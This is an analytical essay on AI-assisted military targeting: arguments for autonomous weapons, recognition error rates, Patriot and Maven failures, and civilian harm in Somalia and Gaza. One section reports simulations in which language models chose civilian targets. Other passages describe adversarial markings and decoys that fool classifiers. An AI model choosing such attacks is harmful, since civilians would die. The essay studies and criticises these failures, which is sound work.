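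Heller's own comparison is also uneven, because it sets an exhausted, frightened soldier against a machine that works as designed. Real machines have damaged sensors, dirty lenses and poor connections, and enemies try to fool them. A fair test would compare tired soldiers with machines in the condition in which armies use them. Heller's evidence that machines recognise things well includes a Chinese system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, such as clothing, with about 95 per cent accuracy, but recognising a jacket in a shop's photograph is much easier than recognising a uniform through smoke.

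Critics also object that a machine cannot feel compassion. Arkin himself cites a wartime study in which only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since disputed the study, but if it is even roughly right, machines that always fired when the rules allowed would kill many people whom soldiers reluctant to kill would have spared. Heller replies that the law does not require compassion, that stress and anger do more harm than compassion does good, and that compassion can also lead to bad decisions.

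Heller is most persuaded by a different objection, that democracies may go to war more readily if machines replace their soldiers. He adds that war would become even easier to start if those weapons also killed fewer civilians. He points out that most weapons of the past century have also made war easier to start.

Some critics concede a good deal to this side. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted, though he still objects to it. Heller quotes three philosophers who object that machines cannot kill for the right reasons, but who accept that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh that objection. Heller himself thinks a state that could reduce civilian deaths by using autonomous weapons would have a legal duty to use them, because the law requires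 armies to take constant care to spare civilians.

### A weapon that can only refuse

A more modest proposal avoids most of these difficulties. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, describe Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of a "maximally just" machine, one that works out which attacks are permissible. They recommend a "minimally just" weapon instead. People would choose the target as usual, and software inside the weapon would call off the attack if it unexpectedly found something on a short list of things that nobody may attack, such as a red cross or a surrendering soldier. Their example is a guided bomb on its way to a railway bridge when a passenger train arrives.

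This design has safer errors. If the software misses a red cross, the weapon hits the hospital, as an ordinary weapon would have done. If it detects a red cross that isn't there, the attack fails, but the mistake kills no civilians as long as the weapon comes down somewhere harmless. A machine that chooses its own targets can make the far worse mistake of attacking people whom no human would have attacked. The minimal weapon could still cause harm indirectly if planners checked their targets less carefully because they relied on it to abort.

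An enemy could exploit the design by painting a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz note that this would be illegal, and suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They also discuss markings that look like ordinary wear to a person but confuse software. One group of researchers put such markings on stop signs, and an image classifier labelled them as speed limit signs every time. A second group then found that detection software, which has to locate the sign in a wider scene, still recognised the marked stop signs. Galliott and Scholz concluded that such attacks were difficult in the real world but needed more research.

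The proposal was an untested concept. It would have saved few of the victims in the attacks described earlier. The girls cutting grass in Kunar carried no protected symbol, and neither did Zemari Ahmadi or the travellers in Uruzgan. The proposal might have helped the British soldiers near Basra, if the weapon had been trained to recognise the orange panels that the American pilots apparently took for rockets.

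The weapon reacts only to protected things that planners did not expect, so it would not stop a commander who had knowingly decided to attack a hospital.

### Warning of civilians near a target

The same kind of software could warn people instead of overruling them, much like the software that Ramos wanted for his Rangers.

Warning of civilians near a target is an easier task than choosing targets, because it doesn't require determining whether somebody is a fighter. The alarm only has to detect a person whom the planners had not counted and alert the crew in time. In Kabul, for example, a second camera with a wider view could have followed everyone near the car while the analysts concentrated on the driver. If children had approached, the alarm could have sounded before the launch. After a launch, a warning helps only if the crew can still steer the weapon away.

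Like a human warning, such an alarm would have to reach the person who can stop the attack, which the analysts' report of children in Uruzgan did not. It would also have to be right often enough for crews to take it seriously, because people learn to ignore an alarm that goes off before every strike. And it would miss anyone the sensors cannot detect, such as a family in a cellar.

An alarm would correct the planners' count of civilians but not their view of the target. Analysts who were sure that Ahmadi was a bomber might have waited until the children were gone and then killed him.

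### The argument for superintelligence

Neither Arkin nor Heller bases his case on superintelligence. Arkin wanted robots that follow fixed rules. Heller thought that giving a machine something like common sense would probably require general human-level intelligence, which he expected to be decades away, if it ever came. A superintelligence would have that ability by definition. If it existed, Heller would no longer need to concede the case of the toy guns, and a stronger argument would become available:

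1. Soldiers and their commanders often attack the wrong people or use more force than they need, because they notice too little, reason badly under pressure, or act out of fear and anger.
2. Choosing a target, and choosing how much force to use against it, are cognitive tasks.
3. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks, including these.
4. *Unstated:* the information needed to tell lawful targets from civilians exists, and the machine could obtain it in time.
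5. *Unstated:* "optimal force" has an answer, so that better reasoning would find the right amount of force for each attack.
6. *Unstated:* the machine's aims are right, so that it would use its abilities to spare civilians.
7. Therefore a superintelligence would choose targets and force better than humans do, and its attacks would kill fewer civilians on average.

The first three premises establish only that the machine would think better than a soldier. The conclusion that fewer people would die also depends on the other three. People who find the argument obvious usually have the first three in mind. The first has good evidence behind it, and the third is close to a definition.

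Arkin's team gave the ethical governor three things that a superintelligence would have to find or already have. The simulation supplied correctly identified targets, the team's table fixed how much civilian harm each target could justify, and the team wrote the prohibitions, so the governor could have no aims of its own. In a real war, a machine would not be given correct identifications. People dispute whether any table of that kind could be right. And a machine that can reason about its instructions may not follow them the way the governor followed its formulas.

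Even the conclusion concerns only the average attack, not the total number of civilian deaths.

### An analogy from medicine

The third premise is easier to believe now that AI has overtaken professionals at some tasks that require careful judgement. One example is MAI-DxO, a medical diagnostic system from Microsoft. *Science* published a study of it on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the result the same day.

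The study is closer to targeting than an image-recognition test is, because the system had to decide what to find out. In each simulated case, it could ask for more information, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results arrived. Park (2026), writing for the Korean outlet inews24, reports that several AI "doctors" proposed diagnoses and debated them before the system settled on one. The system also weighed what each test was likely to reveal against its cost. A drone crew faces a similar choice when it decides whether to watch a house for another hour, call for a second camera, or act on the information it has.

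The difference in accuracy was large. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these figures:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

A cheaper version of the system still reached 81 per cent on the complex cases.

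The choice of humans for comparison matters here too. Microsoft compared its system with individual generalists, and Park reports the technology site TechCrunch's objection that hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The study also measured diagnoses in simulated cases, not what happened to patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, notes that most studies comparing AI with clinicians use simulated or neatly structured cases, which cannot establish that a system is safe in real care. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

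The study is good evidence that a machine can gather information and reach a conclusion better than trained professionals. It is much weaker evidence for the three unstated premises, because the benchmark was built so that something like each of them held. Every case had an expected diagnosis, and the system could ask for the information that pointed to it. Scorers could compare answers with that diagnosis, and the system's only task was to find it.

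War differs from medicine on each point. Patients generally want their doctors to find out what is wrong with them, while fighters hide, dress as civilians and leave decoys. A doctor can order another scan, but a drone may run low on fuel or its target may drive away before anyone can look again. Later tests often show a doctor that a diagnosis was wrong, whereas an army may record a dead civilian as a dead enemy and not discover its mistake. Choosing how much force to use is also more like choosing a treatment than making a diagnosis, and the study did not test treatment. A patient who accepts a risky operation hopes to benefit from it, but the family next door to a target has not agreed to any risk and may gain nothing from the attack.

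A military version of the benchmark would need cases where the available evidence cannot establish who someone is, so the correct answer is to hold fire. It would also need an opponent who can change the evidence.

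## Why do today's machines misidentify targets?

Computers have searched aerial pictures for military targets for decades. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, calls the systems of the 1980s and 1990s "brittle" because changes in weather, light or terrain could defeat them. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. Engineers have since replaced hand-written descriptions of targets with neural networks that learn from thousands of labelled pictures. The networks work much better but still make many mistakes, and even a small error rate can produce many false targets.

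### From a picture to a score

Automatic target recognition usually takes five steps:

1. A sensor, such as a video camera or a thermal imager, records the scene as a grid of numbers.
2. A detector searches the grid for anything of interest and draws a box around it.
3. A classifier gives the contents of each box a label, such as "person" or "tank". Many networks do this in the same pass as the detection.
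4. A tracker links the boxes from one video frame to the next, so that a lorry that passes under a bridge counts as one lorry and not two.
5. The software attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label, and reports a detection if the score is above a threshold that people have chosen.

A network's confidence score often doesn't match the probability that it is right. It may give a score of 0.9 to a hundred detections and be right about only seventy of them. Engineers can correct the scores by comparing them with known answers, but the correction works only for pictures similar to the ones they used. Pierson notes that American intelligence and defence organisations have little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores.

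Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the software to miss more real targets. Suppose that 100 enemy lorries are driving among several thousand civilian vehicles. With a threshold of 0.5, the software finds 95 of the lorries but also flags 60 buses. With a threshold of 0.9, it flags only 5 buses but misses 40 lorries. Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Raising the threshold therefore cuts recall from 95 to 60 per cent and lifts precision from 61 to 92 per cent. A crew that fears an incoming missile will want a low threshold, but a high one better protects bus passengers. Improving both figures at once requires software that is better at telling lorries from buses.

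### Why rare targets cause so many false alarms

A classifier that is right about 95 per cent of people can still flag more civilians than fighters if fighters are a small share of the population. Suppose that 200 of a town's 10,000 people are fighters. The base rate, which is the share of lawful targets among everybody observed, is then 2 per cent. If the classifier catches 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians, it flags 190 fighters and 490 of the 9,800 civilians. Only 28 per cent of the people it flags are fighters, so an army that attacked all of them would hit more than two civilians for each fighter.

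How rare would false alarms have to be for 99 per cent of the flagged people to be fighters? If the classifier still catches 190 fighters, it can flag only about 1.9 civilians:

190 ÷ (190 + 1.9) ≈ 0.99

That is 1.9 out of 9,800, so the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 5,100. Catching more fighters would hardly help, because even if the classifier found all 200, the rate would still have to fall to about 1 in 4,900.

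It would also be hard to prove that a system was this good. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than 1 in 5,100, testers would have to show the system about 15,300 civilians without a single false alarm. They would need to know that all these people were civilians, and the people would have to resemble those in the town where the army meant to use the system.

At a military camp where 9,000 of the 10,000 people were fighters, the same classifier would flag 8,550 fighters and 50 civilians, so more than 99 per cent of its detections would be correct. Precision measured in one place is therefore a poor guide to precision in another unless the share of fighters is similar.

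Extra checks can help if the systems make different mistakes. Vice Admiral Whitworth told The Cipher Brief, while he was director of the NGA, that he wanted several overlapping sources to support each identification. In the town, a second system with the same error rates could check the 680 flagged people. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first system's, about 181 fighters and 25 civilians would still be flagged. A third such check would leave about 171 fighters and one civilian, which meets the 99 per cent standard. But if the first system flagged a herder because he was carrying a rifle, the second would probably flag him for the same reason. In the worst case, all 490 civilians would still be flagged after every check.

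### How Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft

The American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. The battery also sends a coded query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The system can fire automatically or on its crew's command.

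On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. It did not answer the coded query, probably because its transponder had failed. The software therefore had to rely on how the Tornado was flying. The aircraft was descending towards the battery, and its path matched the stored description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

The crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both airmen died. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the description was too broad, because it covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and not just the threat expected from Iraq. The battery was also still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified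 the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April the Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and two Patriot missiles killed its pilot.

The radar measured the Tornado's path well enough, but the software put that path in the wrong category, so sharper sensors might not have saved the aircraft. The crew could have overruled the software, but the board found that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for accepting a machine's recommendation without checking it properly.

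Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, which made these errors more likely to be fatal for friends. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. That rate is far below the 1 in 5,100 needed in the imaginary town. But the crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so two of these eleven targets were friendly.

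Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, argues that sensors can easily tell targets apart in the open sky but struggle in a war-torn street. He is probably right that the street is harder, but the Patriot's record shows that identifying targets can be difficult even in the sky when a transponder fails.

### Unfamiliar places and changing seasons

The Patriot's software compared aircraft with descriptions that people had chosen. Neural networks learn from examples instead, so they depend on the examples being similar to what they meet later. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those in which it is used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds, which are easiest to understand if x stands for the picture and y for its correct label:

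- In a covariate shift, the pictures change, so p(x) is different. An example is a network that learned from daytime pictures and then has to work at night.
- In a label shift, the mix of labels p(y) changes, but each kind of object looks the same as before. Moving the classifier from the town to the military camp would be a label shift.
- In a concept shift, the pictures stay the same but their correct labels change, so p(y|x) is different. If a militia starts using the same white pickup trucks as local farmers, a picture of a white pickup no longer means what it did a month earlier.

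In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measured the effect of unfamiliar images on software that detects vehicles. They trained the software on thermal images from three collections of drone footage and scored it on mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that reflects how many vehicles the software finds, how many false alarms it raises and how accurately it places boxes around them.

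| Test images | Trained on the three original collections | Trained on real thermal images from the new collection too |
|---|---|---|
| The three original collections | 63.3 | – |
| New collection with similar views | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| New collection filmed from much lower | 25.6 | 52.3 |

The drone in the last collection flew at 5 to 20 metres, while most of the training images came from 80 metres or higher. The vehicles looked larger, which would make them easier for a person to spot, but the software did much worse. Its score doubled when it was trained on similar images, so much of the problem was unfamiliarity. Artificial thermal images, made from ordinary colour photographs of the new scenes, reversed more than half of the drop in its score in both collections. An army could prepare for some new places this way if it could photograph them first. But Eker and colleagues tested only whether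 the software could find vehicles, not whether it could tell if they were military.

The drop can be even steeper. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) measured the overlap between the pixels one detector marked and the real target, where 1 is a perfect match. The detector scored between 0.291 and 0.608 on three common image collections, but 0.001 on satellite images of tiny ships.

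Software can also watch for unfamiliar conditions. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines whether three tools detect such a shift and how quickly they respond. Speed matters because a weapon would need the warning before it fired. Ngu, Taparia and Bastian (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, created aerial images with different simulated weather so that researchers could study recognition failures under controlled conditions. A warning would be grounds for a weapon to hold fire, but it would not identify the object in view.

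### How accurate has Maven been?

Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used software to look for objects in drone video. It now centres on Palantir's Maven Smart System. Much of what the public knows about its accuracy comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson.

Early reports of accuracy seem to contradict each other. In December 2017 the news site Defense One (reproduced in Deep Blue Horizon, 2017) reported that software on trial in the Middle East identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, and about 80 per cent after just over a week. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that special forces in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it, and that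 more than half of its detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book, adds that early versions labelled clouds as flying school buses and, a year later in Afghanistan, mistook trees for people.

The contradiction could be due to different places or different measures. If software finds 80 out of 100 real vehicles and also marks 100 rocks as vehicles, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 56 per cent of its detections are wrong. An official who quotes the first figure and a soldier who complains about the second may be describing the same software.

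Maven improved, but its accuracy still depended on where the military used it. Models that were right 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan were right only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the software was less reliable in snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. According to Bloomberg figures cited by York (2024) in the Kyiv Independent, soldiers identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Airwars reports that accuracy can also fall below 30 per cent in deserts such as western Iraq.

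The team could correct some of this quickly. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the Americans collected more satellite images of Ukraine and had companies retrain the software overnight. But retraining requires a lot of data. According to The Economist's review, a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

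Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten false detections per square kilometre, or about 1,000 in an area ten kilometres by ten. People reviewed the detections, so these were not 1,000 mistaken attacks, but somebody had to notice and reject each one.

Maven's best results are in finding things that people overlook. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. In another case Kraus describes, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. The alarms for unexpected civilians discussed earlier need this ability.

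Finding a person or vehicle does not show whether it is lawful to attack them. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven spotted a vehicle that people had missed, and American forces attacked it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that a survivor said the men inside were farm workers on their way home, and that the US military rejected his claim.

Recent accuracy figures are hard to find, partly because the programme has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. Pierson argues that the technology is mature and that institutions have been too slow to adopt it, referring mainly to software that notices changes in satellite images or follows objects for human analysts. Pierson accepts that targeting is harder, because the software may have to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90, and enemies alter their equipment to deceive it. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic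 target recognition on board the drones she had investigated "has not been successful", although the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. The two views are compatible, because software can be good enough to help an analyst without being reliable enough to fire by itself.

### Poor views and deliberate deception

Military targets often take up very little of an image. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that a traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the view of an automatic passport camera, while an object in a satellite image may fill about 0.02 per cent. In a high-definition video frame, 0.02 per cent would be roughly 20 by 20 pixels.

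A second sensor can help machines identify small targets, but it helps less when the two images don't line up. *AVID* (2026) tests this with paired colour and infrared images of tiny aerial targets. With both images, the researchers estimated an upper limit of 3.7 per cent on how often an ideal classifier would confuse the classes. When they shifted the infrared image by up to 12 pixels in each direction, the limit rose to 5.4 per cent, though combining the images still helped.

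Snow and misaligned cameras make recognition harder by accident, but an enemy can also do so on purpose by using camouflage to make a target look more like its background. Maven's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, which suggests that backgrounds matter a lot even when nobody is hiding, although other conditions probably differed too. Thermal cameras can reveal some camouflaged objects because they record heat instead of colour.

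Decoys do the opposite, by making something worthless look like a target. Airwars lists them among the things that hinder Maven, along with snow and dense foliage. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Context-Aware Forensic Image Interpretation* gives some idea of the problem, though it concerns police work. The researchers tested how well three models that interpret both pictures and text, Gemini 1.5 Pro, LLaVA and GPT-4o, could find soldiers in 434 phone images. Some of the images showed civilians or mannequins in a military style. The models found between 91 and 99 per cent of the soldiers, but about a third of the images they flagged contained no soldier. These models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. A weapon that mistakes a dummy for a soldier may kill a family in the house behind it.

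Adversarial patterns are markings designed to exploit the features a network relies on. The marked stop signs described earlier fooled a classifier every time but not detection software, so a pattern that defeats one system may fail against another. A system that passes a test against one set of markings may still be fooled by another set. Retraining can remove a known weakness, but the enemy can then look for a new one.

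### Can language models apply the law of war?

Unlike an ordinary detector, a language model can read a description of a situation, consider the rules and explain its conclusion. If it is also given pictures, it might help with cases such as a man digging beside a road.

Language models can recognise obvious violations of the law of war. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models requests that explicitly broke that law, and most refused, although some explained their refusals more clearly than others.

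Language models did much worse when they had to choose targets themselves. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for the countries involved. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on.

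The simulations were written in text, so blurred images cannot explain these results. A model that refuses a plainly illegal request may still choose an illegal attack when it is one of many options in a long crisis. Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept and warns that it does not predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. More capable models have since appeared. The wide gap between the three models is still a good reason to test each model before an army uses it.

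In an informal test reported in *Could AI Have Recommended Bombing an Iranian School?*, Penn showed five newer models a real satellite picture of a school in Iran. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as a military site, while GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Qwen3.5 Plus did not. This is weak evidence because the test used only one picture and the question asked about military or police activity. That wording may have encouraged the mistake, much as "leading language" over the radio misled commanders in Afghanistan. Qwen also recognised the exact location, so it may have relied on what it knew about the place rather than on the picture.

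*Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that the US military used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and argues that adoption of such models has far outpaced the ability to test them.

### Was Sharkey right?

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, made an early and influential case against autonomous weapons. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), he argued that no robot could tell fighters from civilians, for three reasons. Sensors might detect a human being but reveal little else. A computer needed a precise definition of a civilian, which the law did not provide. In wars against insurgents, a machine would also have to understand people's intentions and predict their actions.

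Sharkey predicted that for the next 25 years, robots would at best be like the BLU-108, able to sense a target but not to tell a civilian from a combatant. The BLU-108 is an American weapon that releases four warheads to search for hot objects such as vehicles. Over a civilian area, it would destroy buses and cars as readily as tanks.

His first reason is now out of date. In 2009 he could say that laboratory systems for recognising faces and expressions did not work on people moving in real time. Software can now find people and many kinds of vehicle in live video, sometimes faster than trained analysts.

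Technology has also made part of his second reason out of date. Neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write a formula for recognising a tank. Language models can work with legal rules written in ordinary prose, and the refusals that Mavi and colleagues recorded show that the models can apply those rules to clear cases.

The law defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, so civilians have no distinctive appearance for a network to learn. If people label every man with a rifle as a fighter in the training pictures, the network will learn to flag herders with rifles. It may then score well in tests, because the same people labelled the test pictures and the score would measure how often the network agreed with their labels, including the wrong ones.

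Sharkey's third reason is the hardest to settle. Heller replies that the law depends mostly on people's conduct, not their private thoughts, which reduces what a machine would have to understand. But it would still have to make sense of what people were doing. Sharkey's examples were insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry empty rifles. A current model might well describe either scene correctly from a clear photograph. We can't tell from Maven's accuracy figures whether a model could do so from a distant drone, when the people were moving and an enemy was trying to deceive it.

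Sharkey's strongest objection concerned insurgencies, in which fighters look like civilians. He wrote that if all combatants wore clearly marked uniforms or carried radio tags, the problems might not be much different from those of ordinary bombardment.

He also called for tight restrictions on these weapons until governments had discussed how the weapons might pass an "innocents discrimination test". Such a test would need thousands of realistic scenes in which the testers knew for certain who was a fighter. Armies have plenty of video but often don't know who the people in it were, even after killing them.

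## What has happened to civilians where AI helped choose targets?

Armies rarely disclose which of their attacks involved AI, and the US military does not always know which of its own did. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student a few metres away. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military later acknowledged killing a civilian and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

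Journalists then asked whether AI had contributed to his death. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, but also that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says these assessments have not covered the technology used to choose targets.

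Nobody outside the armed forces can therefore compare attacks that used AI with attacks that didn't. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, monitoring groups and UN investigators, who look into attacks that seem to have gone wrong. If software warns a crew about a family and the crew holds fire, the event usually goes unreported. We can't calculate an error rate for AI from the known cases, but we can learn a good deal from them about how people use it.

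### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia. The United States had been covertly fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab there for over a decade when Maven reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Shabibi reports that Manson writes that the operational risks of "messing up" were lower there. Those risks were presumably lower for the programme, since a mistaken strike is as dangerous to Somali civilians as to any others.

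In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) used Airwars' records to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, which cover strikes that Airwars attributes to American forces. The second-to-last row is calculated by division.

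| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The number of strikes more than doubled and deaths per strike rose by about a third, which together tripled the death toll. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. By this estimate, the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

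Even a large improvement in accuracy would not have offset the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had halved after Maven arrived, total deaths would still have risen from 25 to about 30. Deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the total at 25.

But Maven may not have caused either increase. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Shabibi adds that the administration let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and that the military relied more on private contractors. Looser rules alone could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike.

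The comparison is also less clear because the "before" period includes the nine months between the rule change and Maven's arrival. Comparing those nine months with the period after December 2017 would be more informative, as would comparing Somalia with a country where the rules loosened but Maven was not used.

Chance could also explain part of the change. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and with numbers this small, the gap between one in seven and one in five could easily be luck. Deaths per strike are even less stable, since a single strike on a crowded house can change the average. Nobody has published which of the 153 strikes used Maven, and Shabibi accepts that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible".

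The US military also disputed the number of deaths. In early 2020 its Africa Command still said that hundreds of air strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties in Somalia, a woman and a child killed near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018. Yet its own internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). The Pentagon's inquiry into the El Buur strike found that the people involved had followed standard procedures, the Pulitzer Center (2023) reports. The strike came four months after Maven reached Somalia, but the timing alone does not show that the software was involved.

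Palantir told the journalists that Maven's technology was "critical" to protecting civilians. The Somali figures don't disprove this, because the strikes might have killed even more people without Maven. But they make it hard to believe that early versions of Maven protected civilians enough to offset looser rules and more frequent strikes.

### A vehicle near Barisha

During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven spotted a vehicle and the ground commander called in helicopters. A survivor, Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had finished work at an olive press and were driving home through the Syrian village of Barisha, about 300 metres from the raid. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

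Shabibi reports that after the military rejected Barakat's claim, NPR investigated and the Pentagon opened a second review, whose results it never released. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, with Manson's book.

Even if Barakat's account is true, a standard test of detection software would count Maven's result as a success, because Maven correctly detected a vehicle and the test would not cover who was inside. The commander had to judge that in the middle of a raid, about a vehicle that nobody had been watching.

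The men might have survived if Maven had not found their vehicle. Until then, they were safe because the Americans had overlooked them. The same ability to detect people and vehicles found the shepherd on the drone video, but there it would have given the crew a reason to hold fire. Better detection gives commanders more people to avoid and more people to attack. Which effect is larger depends on what commanders do about people they cannot identify.

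### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military used a program called Lavender in Gaza. The main account of it, *Lavender* (2024) by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's population. It rated each person from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At one stage it had marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

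Abraham's sources said that early in the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved wide use of Lavender's lists. The people Lavender wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

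If the same error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. The false alarm rate would still have been far lower than 10 per cent, because Gaza had about 2.2 million people and Lavender would have wrongly listed roughly one in every 600. The classifier in the imaginary town wrongly flagged one civilian in 20, a rate about thirty times higher. Even at the lower rate, Lavender would have put thousands of wrong names on a list of people to kill.

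The 90 per cent figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. One of Abraham's sources said that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training examples. If the staff used an equally loose definition when they checked the sample, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives.

People were supposed to catch the remaining mistakes. One officer, whose account Airwars also reports, said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value" as a human except as "a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person working eight hours a day could review all 37,000 names in 26 days. Abraham's sources said that officers mostly used the time to check that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a policeman, a militant's brother or a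 man who shared a militant's name.

The limits on civilian deaths probably mattered more than the error rate. According to two of the sources, the army decided in the first weeks of the war that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant. It allowed more than 100 for some senior commanders. Another program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him at night.

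Suppose an army bombs the homes of 100 men on such a list, and each bomb kills the man and one bystander. If ten of the men are not militants, 110 civilians die: the ten men and 100 bystanders. A perfect list would leave out those ten homes, and 90 civilians would die, 18 per cent fewer. If each bomb kills 15 bystanders, a perfect list reduces civilian deaths from 1,510 to 1,350, or by 11 per cent. In both cases, most of the civilians killed are bystanders whom the army never mistook for militants.

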